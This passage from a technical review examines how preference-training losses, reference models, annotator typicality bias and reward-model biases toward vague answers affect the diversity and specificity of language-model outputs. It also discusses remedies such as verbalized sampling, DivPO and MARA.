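More variety was not always an improvement, however, and Shi and colleagues identify two warning signs. With DPO and IPO, the entropy of the ten most probable next tokens rose and then began to fall, often at about the point where win probability peaked. Across-prompt diversity kept rising after that. They explain that the models were now over-prioritising some irrelevant or nonsensical tokens. With the hinge loss, entropy kept rising, but the ten most probable tokens together lost probability, which made the output more random and can lead a model to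 mix languages. Such errors can increase the number of distinct sequences, so a higher count does not by itself show that the answers became more specific.

The study also does not test SimPO-style training directly. DPO and IPO use a reference model. The hinge loss compares length-normalised likelihoods without one, but it included a second term that encourages the model to keep chosen responses more probable than they are under the reference model.

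### Collapse onto a rare token

In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed evidence on where the probability goes. Their main loss ranks responses by length-normalised likelihood with no reference model. For pairs, it is SimPO without the margin γ. They first trained Llama-2-7B on 5,383 lists of four responses about driving decisions, ranked by how serious the physical consequences would be. The trained model scored the best response highest on 99.5% of 600 new lists. But almost all the answers it wrote itself repeated the string "textt". This token, which the original model had ranked near the bottom of its vocabulary, had gained 89% of the probability that other tokens lost.

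This happened because training had added nearly the same vector to the model's hidden state at every position, for every prompt, and for chosen and rejected responses alike. The output layer scores each token by comparing its vector with the hidden state, so a shared shift raises the same tokens everywhere. It also lowers the scores of chosen and rejected responses by almost the same amount, so a loss based on their difference hardly changes. In four collapsed runs, the shift alone lowered both scores by 15 to 65 nats per token but changed the gap between them by only 0.2 to 2.7 nats.

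Whether a token becomes the top choice at most positions depends on how far below the original model's top choices it started. The tokens that did so typically started 17 to 39 nats below. In 510 snapshots taken during training, none of them became the top choice at most positions until the shift had raised it by more than the typical gap.

Li, Javanmardi and colleagues also showed that the shift caused the collapse. Adding it to the hidden states of an untrained copy of the model made that copy produce the repeated token on every held-out prompt, while random vectors of the same size had no such effect. Subtracting half of the shift's effect from the collapsed model during generation reduced the share of degenerate answers to 60 prompts from 100% to zero.

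When the same training was repeated on 17 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 14 collapsed within six times the original number of steps. In twelve of these, a single token took over. The other two, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-9B, cycled through forms of "collision" and "crash". In Llama-3.2-3B, the clearest exception, the lost probability went to ordinary tokens, and the answers remained nearly as fluent as before. A shared shift toward ordinary tokens could more plausibly produce bland text than a shift toward "textt", but the study did not measure whether this model's answers to different prompts had become more alike.

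### Why some losses collapse and others do not

The researchers then compared several losses on the same UltraFeedback pairs. The size of the lead each loss keeps pushing for mattered most. A logistic loss never stops pushing completely, so they set the limit at the point where its gradient weight falls to about 1% of its value at zero margin. At their chosen settings, the per-token ranking loss pushes until the chosen response leads by about 42 nats per token. SimPO stops at 2.4 nats per token, and DPO stops at only 0.3 because it spreads a total close to 42 nats over the whole response.

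The table gives results for Llama-2-7B unless another model is named. "Top token" is the share of the lost probability that went to one token, and "Former favourites" is the share that went to the original model's ten most probable tokens at each position. The win rate is how often a reward model scored the trained model's answer above the starting model's. The basic training length was three passes through the data.

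| Loss | Training length | Top token | Former favourites | Degenerate answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 1× | 97% | 2% | 99% | 25% |
| Same, with reference model | 1× | 86% | 4% | 99% | 26% |
| SimPO | 1× | 0.4% | 4% | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO, all parameters trained | 3× | 27% | 5% | 80% | 7% |
| SimPO, from fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | 1× | 2.5% | 67% | 1.3% | 63% |
| SimPO, from fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | 3× | 2.7% | 46% | 0% | 34% |
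| DPO | 1× | 4% | 77% | 3% | 68% |
| DPO | 3× | 4% | 77% | 1% | 66% |

Adding a reference model to the per-token loss did not prevent the collapse. DPO avoided it because it requires a much smaller lead per token. Training a base model with SimPO for the basic training length caused different damage. The lost probability spread thinly over the vocabulary, and the answers turned into strings of unrelated words, which a count of repetitions does not catch. When training started from a fine-tuned model with Meng and colleagues' settings, as in normal use, SimPO improved the answers at first and made them worse only after nine passes.

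The "Former favourites" column is the most relevant to the hypothesis. If removing the reference model moved more probability to common outputs, that share should be higher for SimPO than for DPO. Starting from base models, it was 4% for SimPO and 77% for DPO, but the two losses also use very different target leads. The first two rows differ only in the reference model, and the share hardly changed between them. In DPO, most of the lost probability went to tokens the model already favoured, which fits the squeezing account. But the model favoured those tokens at a particular point in a particular response, so they are typical in that context and need not be generic.

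The collapse is not good evidence of what would happen in ordinary chat models. The per-token loss used β = 0.12, while Meng and colleagues used 2.0 to 2.5 for SimPO, and this low β is why the loss requires such a large lead. Most runs started from base models, and most settings had only one random seed. The evaluation result is more worrying. Across 17 runs on UltraFeedback, models that were better at ranking new pairs of responses tended to write answers that a reward model preferred less often (a rank correlation of −0.78).

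Repeating "textt" is also a different failure from blandness. A collapsed model gives every user the same useless reply, so its across-prompt diversity is close to zero. But that reply was extremely unlikely under the original model, whereas the hypothesis predicts a move toward replies that were already common. Subtracting the original model's prior from the score would penalise "There are many factors to consider" but give "textt" a large bonus, so the two failures need different remedies. Anyone who tried the collapsed model would also notice the problem immediately, while a slightly blander assistant could pass most checks.

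### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have measured the response prior of a model's answers before and after reference-free preference training. The nearest figures come from Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, who tracked responses unrelated to the prompt as well as the chosen and rejected ones. They trained Pythia-410M with DPO on human comparisons of assistant replies and recorded how each log-likelihood changed:

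| Response | Change in log-likelihood (nats) |
|---|---|
| Most probable tokens | +5.85 |
| Chosen | −11.90 |
| Rejected | −26.35 |
| Unrelated to the prompt | −27.55 |

Unrelated responses lost slightly more probability than the responses that training pushed down directly. This counts against the idea that DPO makes a model more likely to give any answer to any question. But an unrelated response isn't necessarily generic (a pancake recipe given in reply to a tax question, for example), so stock phrases could still have gained probability. The model was also very small, and DPO uses a reference model, so the result may not hold for larger models or for training on raw likelihood.

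Mouiche and Bahi reduced these losses by weakening the push against a rejected response once it had become very improbable. Chosen responses then gained more than 1 nat, and unrelated ones lost less than 4. The chosen responses' lead over the rejected ones grew by about 8.5 to 8.9 nats, compared with 14.45 under ordinary DPO. In the same test, Ren and Sutherland's remedy reduced the loss for unrelated responses only to 20.27 nats, and chosen responses still fell by 12.20.

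To measure the prior directly, researchers could sample answers to the same prompts from a starting model and from versions of it trained with SimPO and with DPO on the same pairs, then use the frozen starting model to compute each answer's probability after several hundred other prompts. The test needs no new model or data, because Meng and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, the starting point for two of the SimPO runs above, is public.

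## Do judges prefer familiar text?

Annotators may prefer familiar wording, and a model trained on their choices would then learn that preference from the labels, whatever loss function is used. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that this is happening. They call the annotators' preference typicality bias and regard it as a basic cause of mode collapse, in which a model keeps giving a few answers when many others would be as good. In their opening illustration, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee tells the same pun about a mugging each time.

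The argument for a typicality bias comes from psychology. Repeated exposure alone can make people like something more, and people judge things to be more likely when they come to mind easily. They also tend to find text truer and better when it is easy to process, and to accept information less critically when it fits what they already believe. These effects make a typicality bias plausible, but we can't tell from them how strongly it influences people comparing chatbot answers.

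### How large is the bias?

Zhang and colleagues model the reward as true quality plus α log π_ref(y|x), the same likelihood bonus as in the sharpening formula. To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate each response separately for correctness and helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and tested whether the response with the higher length-normalised likelihood under a base model also had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

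At a weight of 0.57, a response whose log-likelihood is one nat per token higher than the other's has a 64% chance of getting the higher rating. Most leads were smaller. One standard deviation in the matched pairs is about 0.6 nats per token, and a lead of that size gives the more typical response a 59% chance. The effect is very unlikely to be due to chance, but likelihood is a weak predictor of any single choice. This fits the heavy overlap Liao and colleagues found between the likelihoods of preferred and non-preferred responses.

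An appendix to *Verbalized Sampling* reports a cruder check with five smaller base models and 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets. The base model gave the preferred response the higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4 to 12 percentage points above chance, but two of the 20 figures are below 53%. With 2,500 pairs the margin of error is about two points, so the lowest figure is compatible with chance. The check also doesn't hold quality constant, so a base model that could recognise good answers even slightly would score above 50%. GPT-4 labelled one of the datasets, so human psychology can't directly explain the result there.

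### Is it familiarity that annotators like?

Two equally correct answers can still differ in quality. One reply about dense sourdough might be clumsily written or drift off topic, and either fault would lower both its likelihood and its helpfulness rating. The fitted weight would then partly measure a preference for fluent, relevant writing. To isolate familiarity, researchers would have to write the same advice in common and less common wording, with equal care, and ask people which version they prefer.

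Even if annotators do prefer typical answers, they may not prefer generic ones. The joke about the mugging is typical for its prompt but would be useless as a reply to almost any other. By Bayes' rule, log p(y|x) is the sum of PMI and the log prior, so a regression on log-likelihood assumes that annotators value the two equally. They might care only about PMI, and the fitted weight would still be positive even though they had no preference for stock phrases. A regression with separate weights for PMI and the log prior would settle this, but Zhang and colleagues report only the combined weight.

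### From a bias to mode collapse

Zhang and colleagues estimated α = 0.57 from the average log-likelihood per token, but the formula for the sharpening exponent, κ = 1 + α/β, assumes that α multiplies the log-likelihood of the whole response. Combining the two scales in this way, with β = 0.1, gives κ = 6.7, which would be enough to make a model produce its most likely answers again and again.

Take two 200-token replies, one of which leads by 0.6 nats per token, or 120 nats in all. If a weight of 0.57 applied to the total, the reward lead would be 68, and annotators would practically never choose the less typical reply. The fitted model has them choosing it about 41% of the time. If annotators instead respond to the average per token, the exponent for replies of equal length is

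κ = 1 + α/(β|y|)

This gives exponents of 1.03 for 200 tokens, 1.29 for 20 tokens and 6.7 for a single token. None of these is an estimate of what happens in training, because nobody has tested how annotators' reactions depend on length. Even an exponent of 1.03 has a large effect when the difference between replies is very large. The reply that led by 120 nats gains another 3.4, which multiplies its odds against the other reply by about 30.

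The argument does establish a direction, but the HelpSteer weights don't show that κ is large enough to collapse a model's answers onto one.

The size of the bias also affects how the losses compare. The generic sourdough reply started with a lead of 0.6 nats per token. Under the fitted weights, 58% to 60% of annotators would choose it if the two replies were equally good. With a majority of that size, the first step of DPO or ORPO would widen the generic reply's lead, but the first step of SimPO at β = 2 and γ = 1 would not.

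### Reward models that choose the vaguer answer

The most direct evidence about bland content concerns automated judges. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models and chatbots used as judges favour answers that are long, list-like, full of jargon, flattering or vague. They call an answer vague if it touches on many aspects of a subject without giving concrete information about any. For a question about the benefits of exercise, a specific answer might be that it reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. Their vague answer is that exercise helps with weight, supports health and enhances well-being.

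Vague answers differ from specific ones in many other ways, so Bharadwaj and colleagues made pairs that were meant to differ only in vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to make it vaguer, then rewrote the vague version to make it precise again at about the same length. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that any traces of GPT-4o's editing would appear in both. Most of the 100 questions were about research on language processing. Because the subject needed expertise, three of the researchers judged each pair and took the majority view as the human preference.

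Four reward models preferred the vague version in about 61% of pairs, far more often than people did. They disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also leaned toward vague answers when used as judges. When such models label preference pairs, this bias enters the training data.

The source of this bias is less clear. On average, the five features correlated +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models exaggerate small imbalances in their training data. The imbalance was obvious for lists, which annotators had chosen 65.5% of the time when only one of two training responses was a list. Bharadwaj and colleagues report no such figure for vagueness, and its correlation with human choices was about the same in the training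 data as in the test pairs.

Lists may also explain part of the vagueness result, because the reward models favoured list-like answers in 89.5% of the pairs that tested structure. In the example that Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the specific answer is continuous prose, while the vague one is a series of labelled points with titles such as "Data Utilization" and "Ongoing Challenges". These titles would suit nearly any research topic, so the vague answer is partly generic. But the vague answer as a whole still names its subject, so its response prior is low.

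To correct the reward models, the researchers took training pairs in which neither response was vague and had GPT-4o write a vague version of the rejected one. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 examples that paired the original chosen response with the vague one and labeled the chosen response as better. The share of test pairs in which the models chose the vague version fell by 29.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 16.5 to 43.2). The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.7 points (9.4 to 36.0), and their scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

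So a small amount of targeted data can change what a reward model prefers. However, GPT-4o wrote the vague answers for both training and testing, so the models may have learned to recognise its style of vagueness. Each added example also pairs the vague version of an answer with a response that annotators had already preferred to the original answer, so vagueness was not its only disadvantage. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a chatbot with the corrected reward models, so it is unknown whether its answers would have become more specific.

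### Rewards that ignore the question

A reward model must take the prompt into account to penalise replies that would fit any prompt. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that reward models may not do this. They scored chosen and rejected responses with a reward model based on Llama 3 8B, then replaced the prompt with others drawn at random from the same dataset. The gap between the two scores stayed centred near its original value.

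A reward model trained on preference pairs can reduce its loss by learning which responses people liked, without learning which prompts those responses suit, because different pairs usually contain different responses. Mao and colleagues split the model's score into a prompt-free reward, which depends only on the response, and a prompt-related reward, which is the remainder.

To separate them for a given pair, they calculate the reward gap after many prompts and look for a constant c that satisfies

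average of σ(gap − c) = ½

The constant c is the prompt-free gap, and subtracting it makes the score difference between the two responses average zero across prompts. Suppose a reward model scores the generic sourdough reply 1 point above the specific one after the sourdough question, and 3 points above it after a question about taxes. If both prompts have equal weight, c is 2, so the prompt-related gap after the sourdough question is 1 − 2 = −1, which favours the specific reply. The generic reply scores higher after that question only because of the prompt-free gap.

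The full method weights each prompt by how likely it is to have produced the two responses. A tax question is very unlikely to produce advice about a sourdough starter, so the sourdough question would get almost all the weight. Then c would be close to 1 and the prompt-related gap close to zero. The method would class nearly the whole preference as prompt-free, although one of the replies is specific to its prompt. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt-free part tracks the full reward closely when few prompts fit a response.

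They use the decomposition to decide which pairs to train on. At each step, they train the reward model on pairs with a small prompt-free gap and return pairs with a large gap to the pool for later. They report that this improves both the reward model's accuracy on new data and the language models trained with it.

A reward model can have prompt-free preferences without favouring generic answers. Clear writing is better than garbled writing after any prompt, and a reward model that favoured long, detailed answers everywhere would be biased against short stock phrases. Mao and colleagues found a weakness that would let a generic answer score well on every question if the reward model favoured its style. Nobody appears to have checked whether prompt-free reward rises with the response prior, which would directly link prompt-free preferences to generic answers.

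*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) addresses the same weakness by training a decoder to recover the prompt from the answer and using the result when training the reward model. An answer that could follow any prompt gives the decoder little information about which prompt it followed. Such a decoder might also lead a chatbot to copy the prompt, as DialoGPT's backward model did, unless the rest of the reward penalizes copying.

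### Asking for several answers at once

If the labels are biased, one option is to change the request instead of the trained model. Zhang and colleagues' method, verbalized sampling, asks the model for five answers and their probabilities. They reason that the most probable response to a request for one joke is a well-known joke, while the most probable response to a request for a distribution of jokes is a varied set. They expect that set to approximate what the model learned before preference training.

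They compared this with asking for one answer at a time and with asking for five answers without probabilities. The first three rows below show 100 minus the percentage similarity of the answers' embeddings, averaged over several models. The last three show people's ratings, from 1 to 4, of how different two answers were.

| Task and measure | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
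|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, embeddings | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, embeddings | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, embeddings | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Verbalized sampling did best in every row, but the plain list gave 59% to 89% of the improvement by the embedding measure. Human ratings showed a similar pattern for jokes, but for poems and stories most of the improvement came from also requesting probabilities. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones, and the smaller ones lost some quality.

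One test by Zhang and colleagues is relevant to generic replies. They had models play people whom another chatbot was trying to persuade to give to charity. With verbalized sampling, the simulated people wrote more varied replies and fewer repetitive fillers, such as the greetings that had padded the ends of conversations. The paper supports the finding about fillers with examples but doesn't count them.

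Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, found that asking for probabilities had no consistent advantage over a plain request for every answer the model could think of. They added up the quality scores of all the distinct answers and divided by the highest total possible for that number of answers. For 200 answers to each open-ended question, GPT-4o scored 24.8% with the plain request and 19.6% when it also had to give probabilities. Llama 8B scored 26.1% and 23.8%. When they moved the instructions to the system prompt, which precedes the user's question and is where Zhang and colleagues had put them, asking for probabilities helped slightly, with 17.5% against 16.9% for GPT-4o. Both scores were still lower than with the plain request in the user's message.

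Zhang and colleagues requested five answers at a time and Liu and colleagues requested as many as possible, so the studies do not directly conflict. Together they suggest that most of the gain in variety comes from asking for a list, and that the stated probabilities help in some settings. In another of Liu and colleagues' tests, 50 answers from a randomly chosen model included 13.7 distinct ones on average when the prompt asked for one at a time, and 27.8 when it asked for all of them. But average quality fell from 4.9 to 3.7 on a ten-point scale, and answers further down a list tended to be worse.

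Asking for a list of answers would restore variety whether the labels, the loss or the sampling had suppressed it, as long as the model could still produce the other answers. The success of such prompts is therefore not evidence that typicality bias is the cause. They also don't help a user who asks an ordinary question and reads a single reply.

### Choosing pairs that reward rarity

Developers can also counter the bias in the training data. Song (2026) argues in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* that research on preference training focuses too much on losses and too little on how developers produce and select the responses they train on. Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) instead keeps the ordinary DPO loss and changes only which responses become the chosen and rejected ones.

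*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes DivPO, a method that samples many responses to a prompt and scores them with a reward model. DivPO uses the rarest of the good responses as the chosen response and the most common of the poor ones as the rejected response, whereas standard practice would pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest. A threshold, ρ, set as a share of the range of scores, determines which responses count as good or poor. If the scores run from 0 to 10 and ρ is 30%, responses scoring at least 7 are good and those scoring at most 3 are poor. Rarity can mean a low likelihood under the model, infrequent words or the judgment of another language model.

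When DivPO uses likelihood as its measure, it creates something close to a typicality bias in reverse. Its pairs train the model to learn that when two responses clearly differ in quality, the less probable one is better. DivPO may also reduce the squeezing effect, because it rejects common responses instead of improbable ones, but Lanchantin and colleagues did not test this.

In their first experiment, they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 10,000 times for a random person's first name, birthplace and occupation in a fixed format. Before further training, the model called more than 10% of these people Astrid. The table gives the number of different entries as a share of valid outputs, averaged over the three attributes. DivPO measured rarity by likelihood in the version with fixed preference pairs and by word frequency in the version that generated new pairs during training.

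| Training | Different entries | Valid outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| DPO, fixed pairs | 20.4% | 99.3% |
| DivPO, fixed pairs | 45.7% | 97.3% |
| DPO, new pairs | 8.5% | 100.0% |
| DivPO, new pairs | 54.1% | 99.8% |

The 45.6% improvement in the paper's abstract is the difference in percentage points between the last two rows. DivPO's figure is more than six times DPO's. The untrained model's score is inflated relative to the others, because fewer than half of its outputs were valid and a smaller sample contains fewer repeats. The task also suits DivPO unusually well. Every valid output earned the same reward, so training could favour rare entries without lowering quality.

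A second experiment did involve a trade-off. Models listed five words for a story with a given title, and with ρ at 30%, DivPO's lists were 74.6% more varied than DPO's but scored 6.4% lower with the reward model. They still scored higher than the untrained model's lists on both measures. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from the DPO model contained 31 different words, and "witness" appeared 11 times. The DivPO model's lists contained 58 different words and had the same average score.

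Both experiments measured variety among answers to one prompt, and DivPO also defines rarity one prompt at a time. A response can be rare for its prompt and still be generic. For example, "Switch it off and on again" would be a very unusual reply to the question about dense sourdough, and only the quality threshold would keep it from being the chosen response.

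## Does a reference model cancel the pull toward common answers?

A reference model cancels the advantage of common answers in DPO's score but restores it in the model that training produces. Both effects come from one equation. Apart from a constant that is the same for every response to a prompt, the score is

r(x,y) = β log π(y|x) − β log π_ref(y|x)

The subtraction removes whatever likelihood a response had before preference training, so a stock phrase earns nothing for having been probable from the start. Solving the same equation for the trained model's log-probability reverses the sign:

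log π(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x,y)/β − log Z(x)

This is the closed-form solution of the standard objective, in which the old probability multiplies the effect of the reward.

If annotators are evenly split between the two sourdough replies, DPO's loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. This happens when training has changed both probabilities by the same factor, so the generic reply stays four times as probable as the specific one. The score leaves out the generic reply's higher starting probability, so minimizing the loss doesn't remove that advantage.

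### The ideal solution without a reference model

If the score is β log π(y|x) alone, as in CPO's comparison term, an even split in preferences between two replies requires the model to give them equal probabilities. The ideal policy is proportional to exp(r/β), with no π_ref factor. In an appendix to *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues derive the same formula for reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty. Entropy here is the average of −log π(y|x) over the model's own responses. SimPO divides the log probability by the reply's length, which changes the exponent, but an even split between two replies of equal length still gives equal probabilities, whatever the margin γ.

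Other splits show the same difference. If two thirds of annotators prefer the generic reply, SimPO's pushes with β = 2 and γ = 1 cancel when that reply leads by 0.6 nats per token, or 12 nats for 20-token replies. Training would settle there wherever it started. In DPO with β = 0.1, the same annotators would add 6.9 nats to whatever lead the generic reply already had. In theory, then, dropping the reference model removes a source of common answers.

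The complete solution can make a very poor chatbot, however. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) trained two models with an entropy bonus and no reference model. OPT-1.3B's output no longer read like human writing. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under the usual KL penalty. The difference was much smaller for Llama-2-7B, at 7.15 compared with 5.48.

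Xiao and colleagues suspect that the cause is the large number of possible responses. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens. If 10¹⁸ of them were sensible replies, then at β = 1 those replies would need rewards about 175 higher than the rest to get even half the probability. By comparison, a reply whose reward is only 2 higher than another's is already preferred 88% of the time. The reference model normally supplies the information about which strings are language.

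SimPO's models write fluent text because training stops far from the ideal solution. The model starts as a copy of what would have been the reference model, and Meng and colleagues train it only briefly. Preference pairs compare a tiny fraction of possible replies, and short training leaves the rest near their starting probabilities, apart from the side effects of likelihood displacement. An answer that is still common after SimPO training can therefore be common because of the starting weights, as in DPO. A reference model also doesn't guarantee stability, since *ECHO* found that adding one to a per-token loss did not prevent collapse.

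### Why DPO's score is not PMI

DPO's log-ratio and PMI both subtract something from log π(y|x), but PMI subtracts the response prior, which is an average over prompts, while DPO subtracts the reference model's log-likelihood for the same prompt. In the sourdough example, the reference model gave the replies probabilities of 0.02 and 0.005. Suppose training moves both to 0.01, and the prior stays fixed at its original value:

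| Reply | DPO log-ratio before | DPO log-ratio after | PMI before | PMI after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Specific | 0 | +0.7 | 6.2 | 6.9 |

PMI separates the replies before any training. DPO's log-ratio starts at zero for both, then measures only how far training has moved them. The log-ratio would also subtract the full likelihood of a typical reply that fits the question well, such as "The dough needed a longer rise", just as it would for a stock phrase.

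Liao and colleagues nevertheless argue that a reference model "naturally cancels prior popularity bias" when the trained model is still close to it, and that this explains why DPO is robust to generic responses. Applying Bayes' rule to both models splits the log-ratio into two differences, plus a term that depends only on the prompt:

[log π(x|y) − log π_ref(x|y)] + [log π(y) − log π_ref(y)]

The second bracket is the change in popularity, and the first is the change in relevance. If the two models are nearly the same, both are close to zero. The whole score is then close to zero, which gives no reason to expect popularity to stay cancelled as the models move apart. If training doubled the probability of a stock phrase after every prompt, the phrase would be no better a clue to the prompt than before. The first bracket would be zero and the second 0.7, so the phrase's entire gain in score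 would come from popularity.

A narrower version of the argument is correct. DPO's score exactly cancels the popularity that a response had before training, however far the model has moved since, but it also cancels the response's original relevance. Liao and colleagues instead set the margin with PMI, to separate relevance from popularity without having to store and run a reference model.

### Equal rewards and small reward gaps

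GX-Chen and colleagues work out what the ideal policy implies for any two answers to a prompt:

log[π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + (r₁ − r₂)/β

The table applies this to the two sourdough replies, starting from odds of four to one in favour of the generic reply. It shows the specific reply's share of their combined probability.

| Reward lead of the specific reply | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
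|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 18% | 8% | 0.001% |
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 21% | 29% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 40% | 99.98% |

When rewards are equal, the share stays at 20% for any β, but when they differ slightly, a small β makes the higher-scoring reply almost certain. An average user might not notice a gap of 0.05 on the reward model's scale, yet at β = 0.01 it would make the lower-scoring reply almost disappear. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a lead of 0.1 multiplies the odds by more than 10⁴³. The ideal policy still gives every answer some probability, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that KL penalties therefore prevent mode collapse. But an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ would never appear in practice.

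To check the formula, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a toy model with 100 possible outputs, two of them good. The first good output had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and the second had a reward of 1 and a reference log-probability of −5.95. The formula predicts that the model will switch from the first to the second as β falls below 0.132. The trained model switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

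In a test with a language model, the researchers asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded either answer equally if the format was right. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed onto a single number, usually 1, which the starting model was already more likely to pick. The equal-reward result can't explain this, since the ideal policy would have kept the starting odds between the two numbers. The runs that settled on 2 are even harder to explain this way, because the starting model gave 2 lower odds.

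Sinha and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which training reinforces whatever the model already samples most, and this fits these runs better. They add that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning to prevent collapse. The reference model's existing bias toward common answers and the narrowing during training are therefore separate problems, and a method that corrects the ideal policy may not prevent the narrowing.

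Changing the type of KL penalty doesn't reliably help. The forward KL divergence averages over responses from the reference model instead of the trained one, so it penalises the trained model heavily for dropping any of them. GX-Chen and colleagues find that it also leaves equally rewarded answers with the same odds relative to each other as under the reference model. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that it can still concentrate probability on one strategy. If every alternative's reward is at least Δ below the best, the alternatives together keep at most β(1 − p)/Δ of the probability, where p is the best strategy's share under the reference model. With β = 0.1, p = 0.2 and Δ = 0.8, they keep at most 10%. Under the usual divergence, alternatives exactly 0.8 behind would keep about 0.1%, so the forward version reduces the concentration but doesn't prevent it.

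*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual divergence a larger role in collapse, arguing that it causes collapse when the model cannot represent the target policy exactly. GX-Chen and colleagues assume a model flexible enough to reach that policy. Both could be right, and which one matters in practice depends on how closely real models can match the target policy.

### Raising the reward of good but rare answers

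If the reference model's head start is the problem, one can compensate for it in the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues call their method for doing so MARA, short for Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation. Among the sampled answers whose reward reaches a threshold τ, MARA selects the one that the reference model finds most probable. This answer z is the anchor, and every answer y that passes the threshold receives the reward

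r(z) + β [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

Answers below τ keep their original reward. If both sourdough replies pass the threshold, the generic one is the anchor. With β = 0.1 and an anchor reward of 1, the specific reply receives 1.14, which makes the two equally probable in the ideal policy. In the sharpening formula, MARA sets the likelihood bonus α to −β for answers that pass, so κ is zero among them. It also discards differences in reward between those answers.

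On the task of choosing 1 or 2, many models trained with MARA learned to give both numbers about equally often while still using the right format. A second experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 English chat prompts with a reward model, then sampled ten answers per prompt on test prompts that call for variety. GRPO and RLOO are standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, and MARA here is RLOO with the modified reward. The quality scores in the first column come from a different reward model.

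| Training | Quality | Variety of word sequences | Semantic diversity | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA improved quality and the variety of wording. With the usual KL penalty, the gain in distinct answers is small relative to the standard error of about 0.25 on each figure. The gain with the forward version is more convincing. Semantic diversity, which compares the meanings of answers through their embeddings, was no higher than with GRPO or RLOO and stayed below the untrained model's. The answers may have differed more in wording than in substance.

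Giving every good answer equal probability is also a doubtful goal for long texts. Unusual wording and additional length both lower log π_ref, so MARA adds reward for them as long as the answer passes the threshold. If one 200-token answer is 0.6 nats per token less likely than another under the reference model, its bonus at β = 0.1 is 12 points. If some odd answers passed the threshold, MARA would have to rely on short training to limit the damage, much as SimPO does. MARA also treats each prompt separately, so it would boost a stock phrase that is rare for a given prompt just as it would a rare specific answer.

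Other proposals correct for different probabilities. Sinha and colleagues divide the reward by the outcome's probability under the model being trained, which directly counteracts the feedback loop. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) instead penalises drift from the reference model only among correct answers. The model can then move from wrong answers to correct ones without penalty, while the correct ones keep their original relative probabilities. This preserves the variety of correct answers but doesn't make rare ones more likely relative to common ones.

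### When the reference model outweighs the annotators

Xiao and colleagues object to the reference model for a different reason. They want a model to give each answer as often as people prefer it, and they show that the standard objective doesn't achieve this even with a perfect reward model. At β = 1, the trained model gives each answer in proportion to its probability under the reference model times the share of people who prefer it. Suppose the reference model gives the generic sourdough reply 80% of the time and the specific one 20%, while annotators prefer the specific one by 60% to 40%. The products are 0.32 for the generic reply and 0.12 for the specific one, so the trained model gives the generic reply 73% of the time instead of the 40% that would match the annotators' preferences.

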